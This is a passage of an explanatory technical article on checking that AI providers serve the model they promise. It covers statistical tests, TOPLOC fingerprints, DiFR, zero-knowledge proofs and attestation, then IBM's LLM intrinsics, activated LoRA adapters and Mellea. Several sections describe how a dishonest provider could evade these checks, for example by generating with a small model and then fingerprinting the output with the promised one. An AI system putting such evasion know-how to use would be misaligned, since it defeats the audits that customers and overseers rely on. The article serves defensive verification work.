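- **Exam scores.** Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84%. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

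Log probabilities give much stronger evidence, because small changes to the weights alter them. To use them, the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model and a provider that releases log probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to 20 per token and Anthropic returned none. Providers have a reason to withhold them, because customers have used them to calculate part of a model's weights.

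If the model is closed, the auditor can use the developer's official service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) takes this approach to "shadow APIs", which are unofficial resellers of well-known models. It applied Gao and colleagues' test to three resellers and found that one reseller's GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 gave answers statistically different from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. It warns that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled questions. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests 16 models and also tries to estimate what share of requests a reseller diverts to another model, which addresses the mixed traffic on which the simpler test failed.

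These comparisons can't detect when the AI company itself replaces the model behind its official service, because the reference changes as well. The hospital could keep old answers and look for a change over time, but it would have no way to show that the company had ever served the promised model.

### Why identical requests give different answers

If the model is open, the hospital can download the weights and rerun a request. It can remove the deliberate randomness by having the server always pick the most likely token. But when Cai and colleagues sent 100 such requests to various services, the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

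The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this kind of error can change which one scores higher, and the model then generates every later token from different text.

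Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the same request can get different results mainly because the batch size changes. Many engineers blamed the GPU's parallel cores, which may finish in a different order each time, but the same batch of requests gives the same results each time. When there are few requests, the software may split one long sum between several cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of addition. The doctor's question might share the GPU with two other requests at night and sixty at noon, and get a different answer, although no text passes between customers.

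In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, researchers sent the same prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights and got 80 different answers, even though they had set the model to always output the most likely token.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines published replacement kernels for the three operations where the order of addition matters (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention). The kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Willison (2025) notes that the released code runs Qwen3-8B deterministically in vLLM, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers built on it. According to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the repeated prompt now produced a single answer, but one task took 42 seconds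 instead of 26.

With deterministic kernels, and the same hardware and software on both sides, the checker can simply rerun the request and look for an exact match. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the GPUs change a model's answers. A hospital with one older GPU could not expect to match a data centre's output exactly, so it needs a check that tolerates small differences.

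### Running the model again with some tolerance

A checker can give the model the prompt and the finished answer together and get the scores for every position in one pass, instead of generating the answer again token by token. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that this processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation does.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider record a fingerprint of the model's internal state. After every 32 tokens, the provider takes the last layer's list of numbers and keeps the 128 furthest from zero, with their positions. Rounding errors affect these numbers least. Storing each number with its position would take 6 bytes, so the provider instead stores a polynomial through all 128 points, which takes 2 bytes per coefficient. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space needed to store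 the complete lists.

The checker runs its own copy of the model on the same text and compares its large numbers with those in the fingerprint. The computer stores each number as a power of two and a set of digits. TOPLOC rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 powers differ, or if the digits differ too much on average. In honest runs across different GPUs and software versions, at most 28 powers differed. When Ong and colleagues secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos, at least 67 differed, and when they used a different model, at least 125 did. They report that TOPLOC never rejected an honest run or accepted an altered one, although it could not reliably distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic on mixed hardware.

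TOPLOC has a more serious gap. A provider could generate the answer with a small model, then run the promised model once over the finished text to obtain valid fingerprints. The fingerprints would show only that the promised model had processed the answer, not that it had generated it. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that one pass over a finished text costs a third to a fifth as much as generating it. This suggests that the provider could avoid much of the cost of running the promised model, although they argue that it would bear the computing costs it was trying to avoid.

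*DiFR* closes this gap by checking the choice of tokens. The provider and the checker agree on a seed, a starting number from which both computers produce the same "random" numbers. For each possible token, the server adds a random number to the model's score and picks the token with the highest total:

| Token | Provider's score | Random number | Provider's total | Checker's score | Checker's total |
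|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 5.02 | 5.32 |
| "continue" | 4.60 | 0.90 | 5.50 | 4.59 | 5.49 |

The checker's scores differ slightly from the provider's because of rounding, but both sides pick "continue", so the penalty for this token is zero. If the provider had returned "stop", the penalty would have been 5.49 − 5.32 = 0.17. A small penalty could come from rounding, so the checker averages the penalties over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

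Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights on 2,000 prompts. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest model to check, with honest runs from a mix of A100 and H200 GPUs. The score is the probability that a batch of tokens from the altered service looks worse than an honest batch, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

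| Change to the service | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.922 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.702 | 0.769 |

Temperature controls how random each token choice is. The check detected even a change in temperature within a few thousand tokens when the provider and the checker had the same hardware and software. A second version of the method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal state and needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. But like TOPLOC, it doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens.

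The shared seed also leaves a dishonest provider almost no freedom to cheat by adjusting the model's temperature. Without the seed, a checker could measure how likely the answer is on average under the promised model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated this check by adjusting the compressed model's temperature until its average matched.

Few services let customers set a seed in a way they can reproduce, so Karvonen and colleagues also ran a simpler audit in which the service always picked the most likely token. They checked about 500,000 tokens from each of five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Groq's results were close to the full 16-bit model's, and Silicon Flow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older format for wrapping the user's message, which probably explains much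 of their difference and is not evidence of cheating. A dishonest provider could also pass this audit by running the genuine model only when a customer turns randomness off.

The checker must decide in advance which differences are acceptable. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest run with another common software library differed from the reference about as much as a run with an 8-bit KV cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left that library out of their definition of normal behaviour, but another checker might reasonably include it.

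Whoever repeats the computation needs the weights and the prompt. The hospital can check an open model on its own computer without showing the records to anyone new. But if the hospital hires an auditor, the auditor can read the patient's discharge letter. For a closed model, only the AI company and those it trusts with the weights can use these methods. The AI company could use them to check a cloud provider that runs the model for it.

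### How many answers to check

The hospital can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If a provider substitutes another model on a share *q* of requests and the hospital checks *n* at random, the probability of catching at least one substitution is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the provider substitutes on 5% of requests, 60 checks give a probability of 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%. This probability is practically the same whether the hospital sends ten thousand requests or ten million.

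| Share of requests substituted | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The provider must not know which requests the hospital will check. The hospital can ensure this by choosing them after it receives the answers.

The calculation also assumes that each check is decisive, which is often untrue. *DiFR* needed about 300 tokens to recognise 4-bit weights reliably, but the support check returns only one word. The hospital would have to combine hundreds of verdicts, and if only 5% of them came from the wrong model, the 95% from the promised model would hide most of the evidence. Checks can also raise false alarms. If each one wrongly flags an honest provider 1% of the time, 60 checks have about a 45% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the hospital should treat one failed check as a reason to test further.

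### How a proof can keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof would let the AI company show that it ran the promised model without giving the hospital the weights. The company does most of the work:

1. It publishes a commitment, a short value calculated from the weights. Nobody can recover the weights from it, and the company cannot later find different weights that fit it.
2. It rewrites the model's calculations in exact arithmetic.
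3. It runs the model on the hospital's prompt and creates a proof for each layer.
4. The hospital checks the proofs against the commitment, its prompt and the answer.

In *NanoZK* (2026), the company also publishes a hash of each layer's output. The proof for each layer has to start from the previous layer's output, so the company can't replace a layer in the middle. Several computers can prove different layers at the same time.

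The company has to commit to its weights only once. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs about training, treats this as work done once for all later audits. The commitment would also have to cover any adapter that specialises the model. A commitment shows that the company uses the same weights every time, but not that these are the weights behind its published test results. Anyone can check that for an open model, but for a closed one the hospital needs an auditor who has seen and tested the weights.

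Exact arithmetic is necessary because a proof cannot tolerate rounding errors that depend on the batch size. The company therefore converts the model's numbers to integers and does the arithmetic modulo a large prime. For functions such as softmax, systems look up the values in a table and prove that each value came from the table. A single table covering every 16-bit input would need 65,536 rows. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes systems that avoid this by splitting the input into smaller pieces. For example, *e*<sup>256*a* + *b*</sup> equals *e*<sup>256*a*</sup> × *e*<sup>*b*</sup>, so two tables of 256 rows are enough for an exponential.

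### Freivalds' check on a matrix product

Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, and there is a way to check a product without redoing it. Suppose a server claims that the product of two matrices, *A* and *B*, is *C*:

| *A* | *B* | Claimed *C* |
|---|---|---|
| 1  2 | 5  6 | 19  22 |
| 3  4 | 7  8 | 43  50 |

The checker picks a random vector, say *v* = (3, 5), and compares *A(Bv)* with *Cv*:

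- *Bv* is (5 × 3 + 6 × 5, 7 × 3 + 8 × 5) = (45, 61).
- *A(Bv)* is (1 × 45 + 2 × 61, 3 × 45 + 4 × 61) = (167, 379).
- *Cv* is (19 × 3 + 22 × 5, 43 × 3 + 50 × 5) = (167, 379).

The results match. If the server had claimed 51 instead of 50 in the last position, *Cv* would have been (167, 384), and the checker would have detected the error.

The server must not know *v* before it gives its answer. If it did, it could change the first row of *C* to 24 and 19 and still pass, because 24 × 3 + 19 × 5 is also 167. If the checker picks *v* afterwards and works modulo a prime *p*, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/*p*, which is small enough to ignore when *p* is near two billion.

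For a product this small, the check takes 12 multiplications and the ordinary method takes only 8. For matrices with *n* rows and columns, the ordinary method takes *n*³ multiplications and the check takes 3*n*². When *n* is 4,096, the ordinary method takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check takes about 50 million.

A hospital using Freivalds' check directly would need both matrices, including the weights. Proof systems such as zkLLM, published by Sun, Li and Zhang in 2024, use a related method called sumcheck. Sumcheck also replaces a large calculation with a test at random points, but the verifier can do the test using the commitment instead of the weights.

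### What the proofs cost

zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a run of Llama 2 13B. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it took another 986 seconds to create the commitments. Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time needed to check a proof, but this is almost certainly a mistake. When *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) ran zkLLM on the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, proving took 388.3 seconds and checking took 2.36. The proof was 183 kilobytes.

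Karvonen and colleagues also calculate that zkLLM would take 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens, while Ong and colleagues give 18 days as the time needed to check the proof. Both calculations assume 803 seconds for each token. But *Sable* (2026), which presents a newer proof system, reports that zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight and token. This matches the 803 seconds only if the 803-second run covered about 2,000 tokens. One proof can cover a finished answer, just as a checker can read it in one pass, so the proof would take about 13 minutes.

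The next table uses the comparison in *Sable*. An active weight is one that a mixture of experts actually uses for a given token.

| System | Model | Proving time per weight and token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 13B | 30.2 picoseconds | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | A large mixture of experts | 0.56 picoseconds per active weight | Yes |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.48–0.75 picoseconds | No |
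| *Sable* | Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts | About 3.4–6.2 picoseconds per active weight | No |

*Sable*'s proofs were 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM's, but *Sable* ran on a GPU with 3.5 times as many cores and doesn't yet have the zero-knowledge property that hides the weights. FlashProve has that property and was about as fast as *Sable*, although its test used a short context of 1,024 tokens.

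Other systems are much slower. *ZKTorch* (2025) automatically converts many kinds of model into proofs, and Karvonen and colleagues put its proving time at 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports about 526 seconds on an ordinary processor for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a model with under a billion weights. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 hardly changed that time, even though this compression makes inference itself more efficient.

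*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Where developers also measured ordinary inference, proving took 10 to 1,000 times as long. Checking a proof took a few milliseconds to a few seconds.

For the hospital, the length of the prompt matters more than the length of the answer. If its documents and the answer come to 4,200 tokens, proving would take between one and two minutes at *Sable*'s rate for a 32-billion-weight model. At the same rate, a model that used a trillion weights for each token would take roughly half an hour to an hour. That is too long to wait before every answer reaches the doctor, but it might be acceptable for a random sample of answers proved afterwards.

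Two other designs reduce the work by proving less:

- **Proving some of the layers.** *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a random sample of a model's layers. It reached Llama 2 70B, although that result comes from a single run. If a provider tampered with one layer out of 80 and the sample covered 8, one proof would catch it only 10% of the time. Replacing the whole model would be much easier to catch, because it affects every layer.
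- **Revealing some of the values.** *Towards Verifiable AI* has the provider commit to every value in the computation and then reveal those along one path through the network. The provider made the commitment in 5.8 milliseconds and the client checked the result in 12.44. But the proof grew to about 3.4 megabytes, and it shows the client some of the weights. A change elsewhere in the network could also escape a single check.

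### Comparing these checks with attestation

Attestation can also identify a model, provided the measurement or the approved software covers a hash of the weights. The table compares attestation with the other three methods.

| Method | Cost | Secrecy of the weights | What the hospital has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests | Under $1 per audit in Gao and colleagues' study | Kept, if an official service supplies the reference answers | That the reference is genuine and the provider doesn't recognise the test |
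| Running the model again | One pass over each sampled answer | The checker must have the weights | Its own copy and computer, or an auditor who sees the prompts |
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 10 to 1,000 times ordinary inference | Kept | The cryptography, and whoever links the commitment to the promised model |
| Attestation | From about 1% to over a third of throughput in most GPU tests | Kept from the operator | The chip maker, the approved software and the machine's physical security |

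Cai and colleagues concluded in April 2025 that TEEs were the most robust defence against model substitution. They measured a throughput loss of only 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests to Llama 3 8B. But they wrote before the TEE.fail attack was published. An operator with physical access could use an attack of this kind to substitute a model and still pass the hospital's attestation check.

For an open model, the hospital is better off rerunning a random sample of its requests, which costs little and doesn't depend on anyone else's hardware. For a closed model, attestation is the only one of the four methods that could cover every request at a reasonable price today. The AI company could add zero-knowledge proofs for a few requests that the hospital picks afterwards. A forged attestation report would not help the company produce those proofs.

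All four methods check which computation took place, but a correctly run model can still give a false answer. Suppose the promised model misreads the blood results and reports that the antibiotic is safe. A hospital that reran the request would get the same wrong advice, and a zero-knowledge proof would show that the company had run the model correctly.

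## Intrinsics: model functions with a fixed interface

The hospital uses its support check to catch answers that contradict the patient's documents, such as a misreading of the blood results. The check is an intrinsic. The name comes from compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a processor. A compiler intrinsic is a function that programmers need so often that the language includes it, such as one that counts the 1s in a binary number. The programmer writes the same call for every processor. If the processor has an instruction for counting 1s, the compiler uses it. Otherwise, it produces several ordinary instructions that give the same result.

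*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues at IBM, 2025) applies this idea to language models. It defines an LLM intrinsic as a capability a program can call through a well-defined interface that is "reasonably stable and independent of how the LLM intrinsic itself is implemented". A companion paper, *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025), extends this independence across model generations and families.

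The comparison with compilers is loose because two versions of a support check may disagree about the same answer, whereas counting 1s gives the same result on every processor. Danilevsky and colleagues allow accuracy and speed to vary between implementations. With a stable interface, the hospital can change the model behind its support check without rewriting its software, but it still has to test the new version.

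### Prompts, tools and functions written on demand

A prompt template is a text with blanks, such as "Do these documents support this answer?" followed by spaces for the documents and the answer. The model might reply with "yes", "mostly" or a paragraph of explanation, and a template written for one model may work badly on another. An AI company could turn the template into an intrinsic by requiring replies in a fixed format and adjusting the template's wording for each new model.

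An external tool is ordinary software that a model asks to use, such as a database of drug interactions. With an intrinsic, the hospital's program makes the call and the model does the work. Some AI companies host tools such as web search on their own servers, but these aren't intrinsics, because the model still makes the call and ordinary software does the searching.

*Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a function, `invoke`, that looks more like an intrinsic. A program can pass it any inputs and require a particular type of result, such as a number. The model then writes the body of the function as code, which can itself call `invoke`. This suits long, open-ended work. In a simulation of a student's semester, `invoke` passed 70% of the tasks that depended on details from much earlier, compared with 62% for a specialised memory system.

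Suppose the hospital used `invoke` for its support check and required a true-or-false result. For one answer, the model might write code that searches the documents for the drug's name, and for the next, code that examines each sentence separately. Both results would have the right type, but the hospital could not measure the check's accuracy once and rely on that figure, because every call runs a new program. An intrinsic, by contrast, runs the same implementation until somebody releases a new version.

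### A separate classifier behind the same interface

IBM offers its Granite Guardian safety checks both as separate models and as adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model without changing its original weights. If the hospital can switch between the two without modifying its software, both are implementations of one intrinsic under the IBM definition. Danilevsky and colleagues don't require an adapter, and note that a developer could instead train the function into the main model.

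This works for a safety check or a support check, because both evaluate text that any model could have written, but not for a certainty score, which estimates how often one particular model is right. A classifier trained on a different model's answers could return a correctly formatted percentage, but it would estimate that other model's accuracy.

Even a yes-or-no interface can mislead its users. *GraniteGuardian*, a page in the software company Mozilla.ai's documentation, explains how to use IBM's classifier through a common function called `validate`. The classifier answers "yes" when a text meets a criterion. But `validate` treats every criterion as a description of a violation, so it marks the text as valid only when the classifier answers "no". If the hospital wrote the criterion as "the documents support the answer", `validate` would reject every answer the classifier found to be supported.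 No error would appear, because the result would still have the right type.

### The five functions of the 2025 library

IBM's first library was for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the question. Danilevsky and colleagues trained an adapter for each function on Granite 3.2 8B, an IBM model with 8 billion weights.

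| Function | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriting | Conversation ending with a question | The question, reworded to make sense on its own |
| Certainty | Conversation ending with a question or an answer; documents optional | One of ten percentages from 5% to 95% |
| Hallucination detection | Conversation ending with an answer; documents | A range between 0 and 1 for each sentence, where higher means better supported |
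| Answerability | Conversation ending with a question; documents | "Answerable" or "unanswerable" |
| Citation | Conversation ending with an answer; documents | The document sentences that support each sentence of the answer |

The library also includes software that prepares the inputs and checks the outputs. For citation, it splits the documents and the answer into numbered sentences, and the adapter returns pairs of numbers that the software turns back into text. The software also protects programs from differences in format. The certainty adapter returns a percentage in the library paper, but Soule and Bergmann's *IBM Granite 3.3* describes a score from 0 to 9. A program that read a 7 as 7% instead of 75% would greatly underestimate the answer's certainty.

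**Query rewriting** helps when a question depends on earlier parts of the conversation. If a doctor asks whether a patient on warfarin can take clarithromycin, then types "What about amoxicillin?", a search for the second question alone would miss the passages about warfarin. The adapter would rewrite the second question as "Can a patient on warfarin take amoxicillin?"

Danilevsky and colleagues tested this on 842 final turns from MT-RAG, a benchmark of conversations about documents. People had marked 260 of those turns as depending on earlier ones. The table gives recall at 20, the share of relevant passages that appeared among the first 20 search results.

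| Who rewrote the question | All 842 turns | 260 dependent turns | 582 standalone turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| IBM's adapter | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| People | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

The adapter did as well as people on the dependent turns. It did slightly better on the standalone turns, because people were told not to change those questions, while the adapter sometimes reworded them in ways that helped the search. Better passages also led to better answers on the dependent turns, where an automatic score for the answers' faithfulness to the passages rose from 0.61 to 0.79.

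These results may overstate how well the adapter would do on a hospital's documents. MT-RAG is IBM's own benchmark, and the adapter's training conversations used one of the benchmark's document collections, the technical manuals for cloud software.

**Certainty** scores should match how often the model is right, so about 75% of answers with a score of 75% should be correct. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the average gap between the scores and the share of correct answers was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 20 for the model without the adapter. The scores apply only to answers from Granite 3.2 8B. If a provider served a different model without saying so, the hospital would still receive scores, but they might no longer match how often the answers are correct.

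A high certainty score also doesn't show that the documents support the answer, because the model may have learned the answer in training. An honest "I don't know" may get a low score because it isn't the correct answer.

**Hallucination detection** is the closest of the five to the hospital's support check. Danilevsky and colleagues tested it on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a collection of model answers that people had checked for unsupported claims. The researchers flagged an answer if any of its sentences scored below 0.1. The adapter caught 77.4% of the answers that contained a hallucination, and 67.6% of its flags were correct. A prompted GPT-4 Turbo caught 90.6%, but only 33.2% of its flags were correct.

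A hospital with similar results would miss nearly one in four unsupported answers. About a third of its warnings would be false alarms, so doctors might start to ignore the warnings.

**Answerability** lets the software decline a question before the model invents an answer. On part of MT-RAG, Granite without the adapter declined 8% of the questions that its passages could not answer. The adapter raised this to 37%, but the share of answerable questions that got an answer fell from 97% to 88%.

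**Citation** can work on answers from any model. Danilevsky and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write answers with citations, then removed the citations and had the adapter produce new ones. When the task was to name the right passage, the adapter and Llama had almost the same F1 scores (59.8 and 59.7), which combine the share of citations that are correct with the share of needed citations found. When the task was to find the exact sentences in long documents, the adapter did much better, scoring 62.0 to 75.4 on four sets of tasks, while Llama scored 26.1 to 62.0. However, Llama's job was harder because it had to write and cite the answer at the same time.

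### Combining the functions

An application can use several functions in a row. Danilevsky and colleagues tested query rewriting and answerability separately and together, using a joint score. A correct refusal scores 1, an answer to an answerable question receives its faithfulness score, between 0 and 1, and everything else scores 0. For example, a system that correctly refuses one question, answers a second with a faithfulness of 0.8 and invents an answer to a third averages 0.6, or 60 out of 100.

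| Functions used | F1, unanswerable questions | F1, answerable questions | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 76 | 50 |
| Query rewriting | 12 | 82 | 57 |
| Answerability | 47 | 77 | 57 |
| Both | 42 | 82 | 61 |

Each function alone added 7 points, but the two together added only 11. Rewriting also lowered the system's score for recognising unanswerable questions from 47 to 42. Measuring each function separately therefore doesn't show how well a combination will work.

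Danilevsky and colleagues also warn that functions can give results that are hard to reconcile. The certainty function might return 95% for an answer that the hallucination function rates as unsupported. Both could be right if the model had learned the answer in training and the documents didn't contain it. The hospital has to decide in advance how its software should handle such cases. For advice about an individual patient, relying on the documents would be safer.

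### How a LoRA adapter changes a model

IBM's adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from 2021. The adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction to some of the model's weight matrices:

*W = W₀ + BA*

Here *W₀* is the original matrix, with *M* rows and *N* columns. *B* has *M* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *N* columns. The rank *r* is small. Training changes only *A* and *B*.

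If *W₀* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, *A* and *B* together have 262,144 weights, or 1.6% as many. A developer can therefore train and store many adapters for one model. But *BA* can represent only some of the possible corrections to *W₀*.

An adapter trained for one model doesn't fit another, because *BA* corrects the first model's weights. Danilevsky and colleagues therefore define an intrinsic by its interface, not its adapter.

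### Why an activated adapter can reuse the KV cache

Repeatedly switching between ordinary LoRA adapters is slow because each adapter changes the weights that the model uses to compute the keys and values in its KV cache. In a toy model that uses single numbers, a token's input might be 2 and the key weight 3, so the cache holds a key of 6. If an adapter adds 0.5 to the weight, the key should be 7, and the server can't reuse the stored 6. The change also affects the inputs to every later layer, so the server has to run the whole conversation through the model again for each adapter.

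Activated LoRA (aLoRA) uses the original weights up to a chosen point in the text and adds the correction from that point on. The program marks the point with a short sequence of tokens. In the toy model, the earlier token keeps its key of 6, and only tokens after the marker use the weight of 3.5.

Greenewald and colleagues prove that the adapter doesn't change any of the model's internal values for tokens before the marker. In the first layer, these tokens have the same inputs and weights with or without the adapter. Later tokens can't affect them, because each token's values depend only on that token and those before it. The first layer's outputs for these tokens are therefore the same, so the second layer's inputs are too, and so on to the last layer.

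Suppose the hospital runs five checks on a conversation of 8,000 tokens that is already in the cache, and each check needs 10 tokens to activate its adapter:

| | Ordinary LoRA | Activated LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of conversation to read again | 5 × 8,000 = 40,000 | 0 |
| New tokens to read | 5 × 10 = 50 | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| Tokens to add to the cache | 40,050 | 50 |

If the server wipes the cache after every request, as *OpenPcc* requires, the hospital gets this saving only by asking for the answer and the checks in one request.

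The input format also affects how much cached text the model can reuse. The 2025 citation function puts a number before every sentence of the documents. If the model first read the documents without those numbers, the cached text and the new text would differ starting at the first sentence, and even an activated adapter would have to read almost everything again. The hospital could avoid this by numbering the sentences before asking its question.

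Greenewald and colleagues measured the speed of activated adapters on seven models with up to 14 billion weights. Each check produced 16 tokens. The activated adapters were about 2 to 7 times as fast as ordinary ones with prompts of 250 tokens and, for most models, more than 20 times as fast with the longest prompts.

*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from MIT and IBM, reports checks up to 58 times as fast with a fuller version for vLLM. vLLM stores the cache in blocks and finds each one by a hash of its tokens, the preceding blocks and some labels, including the adapter's identity. The researchers removed the adapter's identity from the hash for blocks before the marker, so the base model and all its activated adapters could share them. The hash can still include a salt that keeps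 each user's cache separate.

The base model can't reuse the cache for text that an adapter generated, because the adapter computed those keys and values with the corrected weights. The base model has to process that text again before continuing from it, which takes little compute for a one-word verdict but more for a long rewritten answer.

### Whether activated adapters are less accurate

An ordinary adapter can change how the model processes the whole conversation, but an activated one has to work with the base model's representation of it. Greenewald and colleagues found that activated adapters sometimes needed a higher rank to do well.

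They compared the two kinds of adapter on seven tasks with four models and found no consistent difference. The median difference was zero, and the average was 0.6 percentage points in favour of ordinary LoRA. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues say in their conference slides, also called *Activated LoRA*, that the new adapters are as accurate as ordinary ones.

On some tasks, the two kinds of adapter scored very differently, which the averages don't show. Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.1% with an ordinary adapter and 35.2% with an activated one on a task altering Hindi sentences. On a task writing questions about social situations, it scored 52.0% with the ordinary adapter and 88.9% with the activated one. Small datasets and a limited search for the best training settings may partly explain these differences. A developer who switches an existing function to activated LoRA should therefore test that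 function rather than rely on the average.

On IBM's own functions the differences were smaller. For answerability, an activated adapter did better on one benchmark (an F1 score of 82.2 versus 77.4) and the same on another. The share of jailbreaks caught fell from 89.8% to 86.3%. This means about a third more got through, although Greenewald and colleagues call it very little difference.

### Granite Libraries, Granite Switch and Mellea

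In 2026, IBM released a larger set of functions for its Granite 4.1 models, which have 3, 8 or 30 billion weights. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* calls them "adapter functions", although IBM's programming software still calls them intrinsics. The twelve functions belong to three libraries:

- **Core** checks whether an answer meets stated requirements, estimates certainty, and identifies the sentences in the conversation and documents that most influenced the answer.
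- **RAG** covers query rewriting, answerability, hallucination detection and citation, and adds a function that asks the user to clarify an ambiguous question.
- **Guardian** detects unsafe content, detects and corrects factual errors, and checks text against a policy that the user supplies. The policy check can return "ambiguous" as well as "compliant" or "non-compliant", according to IBM's *granite switch 3b prev*.

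Finding the sentences that influenced an answer is different from finding sentences that support it. The hospital's model might base its advice on an outdated line in the discharge letter, even though the current guideline supports the same advice. A citation function could point to the guideline, but the attribution function should point to the line in the letter.

Each adapter comes with a small configuration file that specifies its inputs and outputs. IBM signs the Core adapters so that users can detect tampering, although IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* describes signing as experimental.

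Granite Switch is a toolkit that combines a base model and selected adapters into a single model. Each adapter has its own control token, and an extra layer in the model switches the adapter on when that token appears in the text. Without a control token, the base model runs as usual. The adapters add little to the model's size. In *granite switch 4.0 350m demo*, three of them added 2% to a model of 352 million weights.

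IBM's *granite switch 4.1 8b preview* explains that an adapter can use the text another adapter has written, but not its cached keys and values. Developers can therefore train adapters separately without one interfering with another's internal calculations. They still have to test the adapters together, because a badly rewritten question will affect every later step.

IBM's *Granite Switch* includes a demonstration that compares activated and ordinary adapters on the same hardware. With activated adapters, the server found 73% of the text it needed in the cache and produced the first token in 0.64 seconds, compared with 7% and 2.08 seconds with ordinary adapters. This is about three times as fast, a much smaller gain than the best laboratory results.

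Programs call these functions through Mellea, a Python library. It inserts the control token, runs the model and returns a normal Python value. It also enforces the output format while the model generates. For example, if a function may return only "yes" or "no", Mellea blocks any token that would lead to another output.

Mellea can guarantee that the support check returns "yes" or "no", but not that the verdict is correct. The verdict can also differ between runs on the same input, because rounding errors can change a close decision. IBM Research's claim that developers can now turn unpredictable text into a "reliable, deterministic programming function" therefore applies only to the format of the output.

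IBM Research reports accuracy for one of the new functions, the requirement check. Granite 4.1 3B had to judge whether responses met the requirements in IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Its balanced accuracy was 51% with a prompt alone and 84% with the requirement-check adapter. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on responses that meet the requirements and on those that don't, so guessing would score 50%.

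The adapter turned a nearly useless check into a helpful one, but if it did equally well on both kinds of response, it still got about one in six wrong. IBM Research also says that adapters let small models match large general ones on narrow tasks, but the 51% and 84% figures can't support that claim because both come from the same small model.

### Repeating an answer until it passes

Mellea can also use a check to choose among several attempts. In the demonstration *Granite Switch 4.1 8B*, the model writes a draft without being given the requirement, and the requirement-check adapter then checks whether the draft meets it. The model keeps writing new drafts until one passes or the attempts run out. Soule and Bergmann had suggested a similar loop with the hallucination detector.

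The loop helps when the model produces a good answer only some of the time, but it can do harm when no good answer exists. Suppose the hospital's documents say nothing about the antibiotic, so every draft is unsupported. A detector that catches 77.4% of such drafts would miss 22.6%. If its mistakes were independent, it would pass at least one of five drafts with probability 1 − 0.774<sup>5</sup>, or about 72%.

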